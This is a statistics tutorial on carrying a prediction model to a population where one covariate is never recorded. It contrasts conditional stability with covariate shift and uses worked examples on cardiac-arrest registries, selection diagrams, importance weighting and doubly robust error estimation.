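# Conditional stability and covariate shift: carrying a predictor to a population where a covariate is not recorded

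## Predicting in a new population when a covariate is not recorded

A prediction model is a rule that uses facts about a person, such as age, medical history and test results, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Statisticians call these facts covariates. They fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes, but people often want to apply it to a new population, such as one in another hospital, another country or a later decade. Epidemiologists study this problem as transportability, and machine learning researchers study it as domain adaptation or transfer learning. It becomes harder when one of the model's covariates is not recorded in the new population.

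*Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A model trained on a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital can use a patient's arterial blood pH to predict whether the patient will leave hospital with good brain function. The team applied its predictions to registries in Singapore, Japan and Korea, which do not record blood pH for any patient.

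### Two populations and their records

The source is the population that supplies the training data, and the target is the population in which people will use the model. X stands for the kept covariates, which are recorded in both populations. A stands for the missing covariate, which is recorded in the source but for no one in the target. X and A may each include several variables. Y is the outcome, either a quantity or a yes-or-no event coded as 1 and 0. For an event, the expected value of Y is the probability that the event occurs.

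The data are then usually (X, A, Y) for each person in a sample from the source, and only X for each person in a sample from the target. Missing outcomes in the target are fairly common. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, mention outcomes that need specialised assessments, and follow-up so incomplete that it yields too few events to learn from. In their set-up, the same covariates are recorded in both populations, so the target sample lacks only Y, whereas here it also lacks A.

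### Missing for everyone, or missing for some

Most of the theory of missing data concerns columns that have only some values missing. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (Mitra, McGough and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard classification, which Rubin proposed in 1976 and which sorts missing data by what determines where the gaps fall. Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to any value, recorded or not; an analyst can then drop the incomplete records and lose only precision. They are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values, as when men answer a mental health questionnaire less readily than women and everyone's sex is recorded. They are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing values or on something outside the data, as when a doctor orders a test because of an unrecorded suspicion.

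Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients in a hospital have a blood pH on file. The analyst can learn from the 900 how pH varies with age and heart rhythm and, if the data are missing at random, use that relationship to fill in the other 100. In the target population, nobody has a recorded pH, so any values used to fill in the column must come from the source population. Whether this is valid depends on how the two populations resemble each other, whereas the missing-at-random assumption concerns which patients missed a test.

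Several fields have named this difference. Jolani (2025), in *Hierarchical imputation of categorical variables*, calls a variable systematically missing when a whole study did not measure it and sporadically missing when only some participants lack it. The example is a cardiac biomarker so recent that several of the pooled studies could not measure it. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* reproduces an example protocol whose writers planned to impute sporadically missing values within each study but not to impute systematically missing predictors. Li and colleagues use the term "structurally missing covariates".

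In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied PREDICT v3, a breast cancer survival tool developed on British patients, to participants in a clinical trial. The tool could not return an estimate for about a quarter of the patients in the validation samples because their records were incomplete. Other inputs were missing from the trial's dataset altogether, so the team assumed values for them based on clinical knowledge. The tool's predictions varied substantially between optimistic and pessimistic versions of those assumptions.

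It is possible to force a population-wide absence into Rubin's scheme by pooling the two populations and treating everyone in the target as a person with a gap. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates*, do this for a US health survey that lacks the genetic risk scores held in the UK Biobank. "Missing at random" then means that people with the same outcome and the same kept covariates have the same distribution of genetic scores in both places. As Zhao and Wang stress, this is a claim about carrying a relation from one population to another. The survey leaves the scores out by design, so no process of selection among individuals is there to be modelled. (Their survey does record Y, which makes it unlike the usual target. Anyone who wanted only to predict Y from X could fit that relation in the survey directly; Zhao and Wang want the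 coefficients of a regression that includes the missing scores.)

### The full regression, the short regression and the link between them

A regression, in the sense needed here, is the expected outcome given some set of covariates. Two of them matter. The full regression uses everything that the source records:

f(x,a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The short regression uses only what survives the move:

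m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

m_S is the short regression in the source, and m_T is the short regression in the target. The term "short" follows *Regressions, Short and Long* (Cross and Manski, 2000), which uses "long" for the full regression.

Within any one population a simple identity ties the two together. Take A to have a finite number of values. By the law of total probability, the chance of an outcome y among people with X = x is the chance of y at each value of A, weighted by how common that value is among those people:

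P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x)

Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, starts from the same equation in a clinical setting. Now multiply both sides by y and add up over all the values that y can take. The left side becomes m(x). On the right, the sum of y · P(y | x, a) over y is f(x,a), so that

m(x) = Σₐ f(x,a) · P(A = a | X = x)

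If A is continuous, like blood pH, an integral replaces the sum. The short regression is the average of the full regression over the distribution of A among people who share the same X. This requires no assumption about cause, linearity or the shape of any distribution, but f, m and the distribution of A must all belong to the same population.

Here is the example that will serve throughout. Consider patients who all have the same X, and let A be a yes-or-no finding. Among those with A = 1, 40% have a good outcome; among those with A = 0, 10% do. So f(x,1) = 0.40 and f(x,0) = 0.10. In the source, 60% of these patients have A = 1. Out of 1,000 of them, then, 600 have A = 1 and 240 of those do well, while 400 have A = 0 and 40 of those do well. That makes 280 good outcomes, or

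m_S(x) = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28

The 28% figure is correct for the group, and a doctor who cannot see A should quote it to a patient from the source population, even though no patient in the group has a 28% chance once A is known.

The identity averages expected outcomes, which differs from averaging A and then applying f. Suppose f(x,a) = a² and A is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average of f is 2, but f at the average value of A is 1. As Li and colleagues observe, whenever f is nonlinear in a, the short regression depends on the whole distribution of A given X, not just its mean.

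### Why the short regression is the thing to aim for

A predictor that people can use in the target must be a function of X alone; call it g(X). Judge it by its mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Whatever g is, its error in the target splits into two parts:

E_T[(Y − g(X))²] = E_T[(Y − m_T(X))²] + E_T[(m_T(X) − g(X))²]

We can show this by writing Y − g(X) as the sum of Y − m_T(X) and m_T(X) − g(X), and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because, among people with the same X, m_T(X) − g(X) is constant and Y − m_T(X) averages to zero. Only the last term in the equation depends on g, and it is zero when g equals m_T. So m_T is the best deployable predictor under squared error, and the expected squared error of any other predictor is larger by exactly its average squared distance from m_T.

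The same algebra holds in the source, where we can calculate the errors for the example. Predicting 0.28 for every patient in the group gives a mean squared error of 0.2016. A doctor who could see A, and predicted 0.40 or 0.10 accordingly, would get 0.18. The difference of 0.0216 is the error added by not having A, and no predictor that uses only X can remove it. Someone who assumed that every patient had A = 1 and predicted 0.40 for all of them would get 0.216, which is worse than either.

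For yes-or-no outcomes, squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. The choice of squared error matters, but infinitely many other scoring rules also reward a forecaster for reporting the mean, a 1971 result of Savage's that *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) cites. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the rules that do this are exactly the Bregman functions, a family built from convex functions. Absolute error is outside this family and rewards reporting the median. In our example, the median would be a prediction of "no good outcome" for everyone, which is useless to a doctor who wants a risk estimate.

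Entering a neutral value for A in the full regression, instead of averaging, can give very poor predictions even when the two populations differ only in what is recorded. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) construct an example in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, adapted here to the present notation with convenient numbers. Let A be a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X = −3A + noise and Y = 3A + X + noise, where each noise term is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The full regression is f(x,a) = 3a + x. Entering 0, the mean of A, gives the prediction x, which has a mean squared error of 10. Ignoring X as well and predicting the mean of Y for everyone gives a mean squared error of 2, one fifth as large.

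The neutral-value predictor went wrong because X carries information about A. Among people with X = x, the average of A is −0.3x, not 0. Because f is linear in a, we can substitute this average into the identity, which gives m(x) = 3(−0.3x) + x = 0.1x, with a mean squared error of 1.9. This is only slightly better than predicting the mean, but no predictor that uses X alone can do better. Zhou and colleagues prove that with other coefficients, the neutral-value predictor can be worse than predicting the mean by an arbitrarily large factor.

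### Overlap and identification

We need two more terms before asking how to learn m_T. The first is overlap, which means that every covariate pattern found in the target can also occur in the source. Overlap fails, for example, if the target includes children but the source admitted only adults. Steingrimsson and colleagues state it as a condition on X, that wherever the target has people with X = x, the probability of belonging to the source given X = x is above zero. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which predicts outcomes for students, adopts the same condition. Overlap still holds if a pattern is rare in the source and common in the target, although the estimates will be less reliable.

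When the argument involves A, "pattern" has to mean the pair (x,a). If every source patient in our example had A = 1, the source would still contain people with the right X, but we couldn't learn the 10% figure for A = 0 from them.

The other term, "identified", has more than two dozen uses in econometrics by the count of Lewbel (2018) in *The Identification Zoo*, which argues that they share one basic meaning. A quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. This definition assumes unlimited data of the kind one has, so it ignores the uncertainty that comes from small samples. If a quantity is not identified, collecting more of the same data will not help.

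The averaging identity works in only one direction: f and the distribution of A given X determine m, but m and that distribution do not determine f. Manski studies the reverse problem, in which a clinician has a published risk score based on some covariates but knows more than those covariates about the patient. Suppose we knew only that 28% of the group do well and that 60% have A = 1. Manski's formula for yes-or-no outcomes then puts f(x,1) anywhere between 0 and about 0.47, and f(x,0) anywhere between 0 and 0.70. The true values, 0.40 and 0.10, lie inside those ranges, but so do many other pairs that average to 0.28.

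Full records from the source identify its f and m_S at every pattern the source contains. One could compute the short regression in the target, m_T, directly from target outcomes, or through the identity from the target's own f and distribution of A given X. A target sample of X alone provides none of these, however large, so m_T is identified only if some assumption ties it to the source.

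## How the two assumptions differ, and when one implies the other

The assumption that links m_T to the source usually concerns either the outcome given all covariates or the outcome given only the covariates recorded in the target. Either version can hold when the other fails.

### Two statements about what stays the same

Conditional stability holds when people with the same X and the same A have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations:

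P_T(Y | X, A) = P_S(Y | X, A)

The name comes from Li and colleagues, who published it in May 2026. Under this assumption, the full regression f(x,a) is the same in both populations, so it needs no subscript. The distribution of X may differ, and so may the distribution of A, even among people with the same X.

Before the assumption had its current name, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) made it about variables missing from their training data, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. In their example, a model learns from the general population that obesity predicts heart disease, and a drug rehabilitation centre then uses it on former smokers. Smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease, so low weight no longer indicates lower risk. The relation between obesity and heart disease has changed, although the risk for a person of given weight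 and smoking history may be the same as before.

Covariate shift on X leaves A out:

P_T(Y | X) = P_S(Y | X)

Under covariate shift on X, only the distribution of X differs between the source and the target. The term goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which dealt with surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, express the assumption through the ratio of the joint density of X and Y in the target to their joint density in the source. Under covariate shift, this ratio depends on x but not on y, and it equals the importance weight.

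Replacing X with (X, A) in the definition of covariate shift gives conditional stability. Conditional stability is therefore covariate shift for the full set of covariates, and the term "covariate shift" means little unless the covariates are specified. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) divides the difference between two populations into a covariate shift, in the distribution of X, and a conditional shift, in the distribution of Y given X. A researcher at the rehabilitation centre who recorded only obesity would correctly find a conditional shift, while a colleague who also recorded smoking might correctly find only a covariate shift.

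Both assumptions allow the overall outcome rate to change. In Li and colleagues' data, 19.3% of the American patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 3.1% to 4.2% in the three Asian registries. Li and colleagues point out that conditional stability is compatible with this difference, because the mix of X and A may differ. Covariate shift on X is compatible with it too, because recorded covariates also differ. All of the registries record heart rhythm, and about 43% of the American patients had a rhythm that a defibrillator can treat, compared with 7% to 17% of the Asian patients.

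### Neither assumption implies the other

Return to the patients who all have the same X, and compare the source with two possible targets:

| Population | Share with A = 1 | Good outcomes if A = 1 | Good outcomes if A = 0 | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Target where A = 1 is rarer | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Target where A matters less | 60% | 30% | 25% | 0.28 |

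Where A = 1 is rarer, the rates of 40% and 10% are the same as in the source, so conditional stability holds. The short regression is now

m_T(x) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.13

and covariate shift on X fails. A doctor who went on quoting 28% would be giving patients more than double their true chance. Even the best predictor that uses X alone has a mean squared error of 0.1131 in this group; quoting 28% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, which makes the error about 20% larger. We can also see the failure in Lang and colleagues' ratio. Within this group the ratio of target to source is 0.13/0.28, about 0.46, for good outcomes and 0.87/0.72, about 1.21, for poor ones. No weight that depends only on X can equal both.

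Where A matters less, the full regression has changed for both kinds of patient, by 10 points for one and 15 for the other, so conditional stability fails. But the changes cancel:

m_T(x) = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.28

Covariate shift on X holds, and the doctor can go on quoting 28%.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that the target with 13% is close to the rule. If covariate shift and overlap hold for a full set of covariates and we discard some of them, covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold for every such target if and only if the remaining covariates are sufficient in the source, meaning that the discarded ones add no information about Y. Here that would require f(x,1) = f(x,0). So losing any covariate that improved predictions in the source can break covariate shift.

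Losing detail within a covariate can have the same effect. Tasche gives an example in which covariate shift holds for a continuous covariate but fails once the analyst records only whether its value is above or below a threshold. If the source records exact ages and the target records only ten-year age bands, a person's exact age within the band is a missing covariate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises the same concern about text. The full set of variables is the raw text, and a model that works from a numerical representation of it cannot use whatever the representation leaves out.

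This fragility is specific to assumptions about Y given the covariates. Suppose instead that, among people with the same outcome, the covariates have the same distribution in both populations. If this holds for X and A together, summing over the values of A shows that it also holds for X alone, so the assumption still holds when A is dropped.

### Adding a stable distribution of A given X

Conditional stability does imply covariate shift on X if people with the same X also have the same distribution of A in both populations. The proof takes three lines:

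P_T(y | x) = Σₐ P_T(y | x, a) · P_T(a | x)

= Σₐ P_S(y | x, a) · P_S(a | x)

= P_S(y | x)

The first and last steps each apply the law of total probability within a single population. The middle step uses conditional stability to replace the first factor and the stable distribution of A given X to replace the second. Overlap on X is enough. If a pair (x,a) occurs in the target, then x occurs in the source, and since A has the same distribution given x in both populations, the pair occurs in the source too.

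Together, the two conditions are equivalent to A and Y having the same joint distribution given X in both populations. This is stronger than covariate shift on X, which can hold without it. For example, in the target where A matters less, the share with A = 1 is still 60% and m(x) is still 0.28, but conditional stability fails.

Li and colleagues observe that fitting Y to X in the source and using the result in the target implicitly assumes that the distribution of A given X is stable. Strictly, the practice requires this only if one accepts conditional stability, and even then there are coincidental exceptions. Li and colleagues doubt that the assumption usually holds, because when a covariate is not recorded for a whole population, its distribution has typically shifted as well. Such a shift is plausible for epinephrine dose, which depends on local protocol, but less clear for blood pH.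 Omitting pH from a registry form does not change patients' pH, although slower ambulances might.

Both assumptions can hold even if the distribution of A given X changes. With a yes-or-no A, this is possible only if A makes no difference to the outcome. With more values, the changes can cancel out. Suppose A has three levels and, among patients with X = x, good outcomes occur in 10%, 25% and 40% of those at each level. If 20%, 60% and 20% of the source patients are at these levels, but 40%, 20% and 40% of the target patients, then m(x) is 0.25 in both populations, though only by luck.

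When Y is not binary, covariate shift on X is also a stronger assumption than necessary for prediction. It requires the whole distribution of Y given X to stay the same, whereas the best predictor under squared error depends only on that distribution's mean.

### How large the gap can be

Under conditional stability, both short regressions average the same f, so we can subtract one from the other:

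m_T(x) − m_S(x) = Σₐ f(x,a) · [P_T(a | x) − P_S(a | x)]

For the target where A = 1 is rarer, this is 0.40 × (−0.5) + 0.10 × 0.5 = −0.15, the fall from 0.28 to 0.13. If conditional stability fails, the bracketed differences multiply the source's full regression, f_S, and there is a further term:

Σₐ [f_T(x,a) − f_S(x,a)] · P_T(a | x)

In the target where A matters less, the distribution of A has not changed, so the gap is just this further term, 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.

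The formula becomes simpler when f is linear in a. Write f(x,a) = b(x) + c(x) · a, where c(x) is the coefficient of A. Then b(x) cancels, and

m_T(x) − m_S(x) = c(x) · (E_T[A | X = x] − E_S[A | X = x])

The gap is the coefficient of A times the change in the mean of A among people with the same x. It always takes this form when A is binary. In our example, the coefficient is 0.30 and the mean of A falls by 0.5, so the gap is again −0.15.

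*Causal effect on a target population* (2021) gives a similar result for treatment effects carried from a trial to a wider population. When a covariate is wholly unobserved, the bias depends on how strongly it modifies the treatment effect and how much its mean differs between the trial and the target. The analysis assumes that the unobserved covariate is independent of the observed ones, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. Under this assumption, the overall difference in the mean can be used in place of the difference among people with the same x.

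Without that independence, comparing overall means can mislead. Patients average 72 years of age in Li and colleagues' Japanese registry and 64 in the American one. Suppose older patients have a lower blood pH, to the same extent in both countries. The mean pH would then be lower in Japan, but m would not change, because patients of the same age would have the same distribution of pH in both countries. The overall means can also be equal even though pH differs between the countries at every age. And if f is nonlinear in a, a change in the spread of A alone can change m.

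A bound covers every shape of f. The total variation distance between the two distributions of A given x is

TV(x) = ½ Σₐ |P_T(a | x) − P_S(a | x)|

This is the smallest share of people whose value of A would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Under conditional stability,

|m_T(x) − m_S(x)| ≤ [maxₐ f(x,a) − minₐ f(x,a)] · TV(x)

Some values of A become more common in the target and others less common. The gains in probability add up to TV(x), and so do the losses. The gap is largest when all the gains go to the value of A with the highest f and all the losses come from the value with the lowest f, or the other way round.

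When A = 1 is rarer, the range of f is 0.30 and the total variation distance is 0.5, so the bound is 0.15, which equals the actual gap. In the three-level example, the range is again 0.30 and the distance is 0.4, so the bound is 0.12, but the actual gap is zero.

The bound is most useful when one factor is clearly small. If the expected outcome varies with A by at most 3 percentage points among people with the same X, then m_T cannot differ from m_S by more than 3 points, however different the populations are. The analyst can estimate that range from the source, but not the total variation distance, which depends on the target's unrecorded distribution of A.

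### Why the populations differ

Which assumption is believable depends on what makes the populations different. A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, add nodes to such a diagram to show where two populations differ, and call the result a selection diagram. Arrows run from these nodes to every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. If a variable has no such arrow, the analyst is assuming that it arises the same way in both. For simplicity, the diagrams below use one added node, called "population".

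Pearl and Bareinboim studied how to carry over the effects of treatments. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, apply the diagrams to prediction and call a predictor stable if it does not depend on the extra nodes. In these terms, conditional stability means that Y is independent of population among people with the same X and A, while covariate shift on X means that Y is independent of population among people with the same X.

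We can read such independence from the paths between two variables. A path through A is open if A is a link in a chain (→ A →) or a common cause (← A →), and comparing only people with the same value of A closes it. A path on which two arrows meet at A (→ A ←) is closed, and comparing only people with the same value of A, or of something that A causes, opens it. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coins. The tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin came up tails, if one is a head, the other must be tails.

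#### The population changes A, and A affects Y

population → A → Y ← X

Comparing people with the same A closes the path from population to Y, so conditional stability holds, but comparing people with the same X leaves the path open, so covariate shift on X fails. This diagram fits both the target where A = 1 is rarer and the rehabilitation centre, where the new population has more smokers.

Covariate shift on X can fail even if A has the same overall distribution everywhere. In an example of Pearl and Bareinboim, age shapes how people respond to a treatment. Language skill has no effect of its own, but it reflects age. Suppose that New York and Los Angeles have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger. Then people with the same skill will tend to differ in age between the two cities, and so in how they respond. Let X be skill and A be age, and treat the response as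 Y:

population → X ← A → Y

The path opens when we compare people with the same skill and closes when we compare people of the same age, so conditional stability holds even though only X has changed in the population.

As this example shows, covariate shift on X can fail even if the populations differ only in how X arises. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, derive covariate shift from such a model, but in their model the background causes of X are independent of those of Y. A missing covariate that affects both X and Y breaks that independence. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, consider this the usual situation. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every population, but a linear regression of Y on X fitted to the pooled data has a negative slope because the mean of a hidden common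 cause differs between populations.

#### A is a consequence of Y, and sites produce or record it differently

X → Y → A ← population

Here A might be the result of a test for a disease that the patient already has. The arrows from Y and population meet at A, so the path between them is closed unless we condition on A. Covariate shift on X therefore holds, but conditional stability fails because comparing people with the same A opens the path.

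The target where A matters less fits this diagram if we read Y as having the disease. In the source, the test is positive for 86% of patients with the disease and 50% of those without it. In the target, the figures are 64% and 58%, so the test is nearly useless. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 28% to 40% in the source, but only to 30% in the target. How well the test works has no bearing on how many patients with this X have the disease. (It is a coincidence that 60% test positive in both places.)

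A covariate that doctors record before the outcome occurs cannot be a consequence of it, so this exact diagram suits diagnosis better than prognosis. But an unrecorded common cause of A and Y can create the same problem:

population → A ← unrecorded cause → Y

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) works through such a path, where conditioning on the covariate creates the dependence on population that the analyst wanted to remove. Total epinephrine dose, one of the covariates missing from Li and colleagues' target registries, may be an example. Ambulance crews repeat the dose while the heart fails to restart, so a large total partly indicates that the patient is doing badly. Under a protocol with more frequent doses, the same total would indicate a less severe case, and f would change. If the drug also affects the outcome, as in the chain from population to A to Y, covariate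 shift on X also fails.

Jalaldoust and colleagues simulated this problem with ten covariates that cause the outcome and an eleventh that is a noisy measurement of a hidden cause of the outcome. The noise is slight in the source populations and overwhelming in the target. A classifier that uses all eleven covariates is wrong 1% of the time in one source population and 49% of the time in the target, while one that uses only the ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in every population. If the eleventh covariate were the one not recorded, its absence would have prevented a serious mistake.

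Dropping A is not always enough. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, a hospital diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, more readily at some hospitals than at others, and smoking is not recorded. Comparing patients with the same aspirin use opens a path from the hospital, through aspirin and smoking, to cancer. If aspirin use is the missing covariate and chest pain is kept, comparing patients with the same chest pain still opens this path, because aspirin relieves chest pain. Both assumptions then fail, even though the hospital does not directly influence who has cancer.

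#### The population changes Y directly

population → Y, with X and A also affecting Y

No covariate lies on the arrow from population to Y, so conditioning on covariates cannot block that path. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that no set of covariates is then stable. Both assumptions generally fail in this case, although they could still hold if the changes happened to cancel.

This diagram raises a problem for the cardiac arrest study. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate of good outcomes in Asia partly to differences in care after the arrest. They also argue that the lower rate is consistent with conditional stability because differences in X and A could produce it. But their X is age, sex, heart rhythm, and whether anyone witnessed the arrest or gave CPR, and their A is response time, epinephrine dose and blood pH. Neither includes hospital care after the arrest. If that care differs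 between countries and affects recovery, it amounts to an arrow from population to Y.

The same arrow appears in diagnosis when a disease is more common in one population than another for reasons that the covariates do not capture. Suppose the disease becomes rarer among patients with our X, so that m(x) falls from 0.28 to 0.13, while the test works as it did in the source. The probability of disease then falls from 40% to about 20% after a positive result, and from 10% to about 4% after a negative result. In the target where A = 1 is rarer, m_T is the same, but the full regression has not changed from the source.

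According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), if the covariates cause the outcome and only their distribution changes, a model's predicted probabilities still match the observed frequencies, though the model may become better or worse at distinguishing people who will have the outcome from those who won't. If the outcome causes the covariates and only its frequency changes, the model distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but its predicted probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies.

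## Assuming the outcome given the remaining covariates is stable

The simplest way to handle a missing covariate is to drop it, regress Y on the remaining covariates X in the source, and apply the result in the target. If covariate shift on X holds, the target regression function m_T equals the source regression function m_S, and no other predictor based on X alone has a lower expected squared error in the target.

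This assumption has several advantages. It gives a single answer, because source records determine m_S at every x they contain, so analysts who share the assumption and have enough data will agree. It needs no model of A in either population. Outcomes can also refute it, because it concerns only X and Y, which can both eventually be recorded in the target. In our running example, it implies that about 28 of the first 100 target patients will do well, give or take 4 or 5, so a hospital that counted 13 would have strong evidence against it. We can't check conditional stability directly in this way, however many outcomes we observe, because A remains unrecorded in the target.

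Dropping A can also be the safer choice. If A is a diagnostic test that two hospitals run differently, a positive result means something different at each, but the share of patients with the disease may be the same. If A adds little to the prediction from X, then under conditional stability a change in A's distribution can change the short regression only slightly.

### Using the short regression unchanged

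Under covariate shift on X, a clinic can apply m_S to any patient whose x occurs in the source, without a sample from its own population. Where overlap fails, the prediction is an extrapolation. For example, a model fitted to adults will return a number for a child, but the stability of Y given X among adults gives no reason to trust it.

In practice, analysts have only a model fitted to a finite sample, not m_S itself, and the mix of patients in the target then starts to matter. Steingrimsson and colleagues distinguish correctly specified models, which reproduce m_S exactly for some choice of parameters, from misspecified ones. For a correctly specified model, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data is the best method because its estimates have the smallest variance in large samples. A misspecified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, must be wrong for some covariate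 values, and the analyst would prefer these to be values that few people in the target have.

### Weighting the source to resemble the target

Importance weights adjust the source sample to match the target's covariate distribution. Suppose that 80% of source patients are younger and 20% are older, while the target has 40% and 60%. The weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. Counting each younger patient as half a person and each older patient as three gives the source the target's age mix.

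The same weights turn errors in the source into an estimate of error in the target. Let g be any predictor that uses X, and let L(y, g(x)) be the loss when it predicts g(x) and the outcome is y; the loss might be the squared error. With each sum running over all pairs (x, y), the expected loss in the target is

E_T[L(Y, g(X))] = Σ P_T(x) · P_T(y | x) · L(y, g(x))

= Σ P_T(x) · P_S(y | x) · L(y, g(x))

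= Σ w(x) · P_S(x) · P_S(y | x) · L(y, g(x))

= E_S[w(X) · L(Y, g(X))]

The second line uses covariate shift on X. The third replaces P_T(x) with w(x) · P_S(x), where w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x) is the importance weight, and overlap prevents division by zero. The last line contains only source outcomes. If the predictor's mean squared error is 0.10 among younger patients and 0.20 among older ones, its error in the source is 0.12. Weighting the source errors gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.16, which is its error in the target.

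The derivation does not require g to be a good predictor. Steingrimsson and colleagues emphasise that the analyst must assume the relation between X and Y is the same in both populations, but need not know its form. The derivation does require the whole distribution of Y given X to be the same, not just its mean. If a continuous outcome had the same mean given X in both populations but a wider spread in the target, m_S would still be the best predictor, but the weighted source error would underestimate the target error. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no outcome, because its mean determines its distribution.

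An analyst can obtain the weights with an ordinary classifier, which avoids the harder problem of estimating two densities of many covariates. The classifier is fitted to the pooled samples and estimates the odds that a person with a given x comes from the target. With 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients in the age example, the pool contains 200 older patients from the source and 300 from the target, so the odds are 1.5. For younger patients the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Both are half the true weights because the target sample is half as large as the source sample. This constant factor doesn't affect the fitted model, and dividing by the size of the target sample instead of the source sample removes it from the error estimate.

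Fitting the model with these weights minimises an estimate of its error in the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which the outcome depends on X and X², the noise grows with X, and people with larger X are more likely to belong to the target. They fitted one regression with the squared term and one without it, and averaged the mean squared errors over 10,000 runs:

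| Model and fit | True error in target | Error in source | Weighted source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unweighted | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Correct, weighted | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| No squared term, unweighted | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| No squared term, weighted | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

Weighting helped the misspecified model and slightly harmed the correct one. Even the correct model had twice as much error in the target as in the source, because the target has more people in the range where outcomes are noisy. Choosing between models also requires weighted errors. An analyst who compared the two misspecified fits by their source error would choose the one with an error of 34.5 over the one with 43.6, and end up with the larger error in the target. Cross-validation has the same problem when analysts use error on held-out source data to choose a model's settings.

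The simulation satisfies covariate shift by construction, and its weights come from a model of the right form. It therefore confirms the algebra, but real weights can behave worse. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, explain that a few source records with very large weights can dominate the fit and inflate its variance. Even the mild weights in the age example increase the variance. A common rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by the average squared weight, which here is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones.

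A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the unweighted fit, a power of 1 gives the fully weighted fit, and a power of one half shrinks a weight of 3 to about 1.7. Analysts have usually picked a single power, but Zhang and colleagues fit the model at several powers and average the results, choosing the mix from the data. They prove that with a misspecified model, their average does as well in large samples as the best mix of the candidate fits, and that with a correct model, the average ends up close to the unweighted fit.

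How much weighting matters in practice depends on how flexible the model is. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* uses Flemish students' financial literacy scores to predict the missing scores of students in Wallonia, the other large region of Belgium. The model is a sum of many small decision trees and explains about 73% of the variation in Flemish scores in cross-validation. Weighting hardly changed its performance, which the paper takes as a hint that the two regions' covariates do not differ severely. But even if they did, weighting would hardly change the performance of a regression flexible enough to come close to m_S everywhere. The paper also notes that weighting has no direct benefit for individual predictions, which need only the expected outcome given X. Without Walloon scores, comparing the weighted and unweighted models also cannot show whether the relation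 between covariates and literacy is the same in both regions.

### Error estimates with two chances to be right

The weighted error estimate depends on having the right weights. An alternative is to model the loss. Let h(x) be the expected loss among source patients with X = x. If the model of h is right, averaging it over the target's sample of X estimates the expected loss in the target.

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two methods. Their estimate is

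average over the target of h(X) + weighted average over the source of [L(Y, g(X)) − h(X)]

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it needs either h or the weights to be right, but not both. If h is right, the bracketed differences average to zero at every x, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted average of h over the source equals its average over the target, so the two cancel and leave the weighted loss.

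In the age example, suppose the analyst overlooks age when modelling the loss and sets h to 0.12 for everyone. The first term is then 0.12. The second is 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) + 0.2 × 3 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.04, so the total is 0.16, which is correct. If the analyst instead models the loss correctly but sets all the weights to 1, the first term is already 0.16 and the second is zero.

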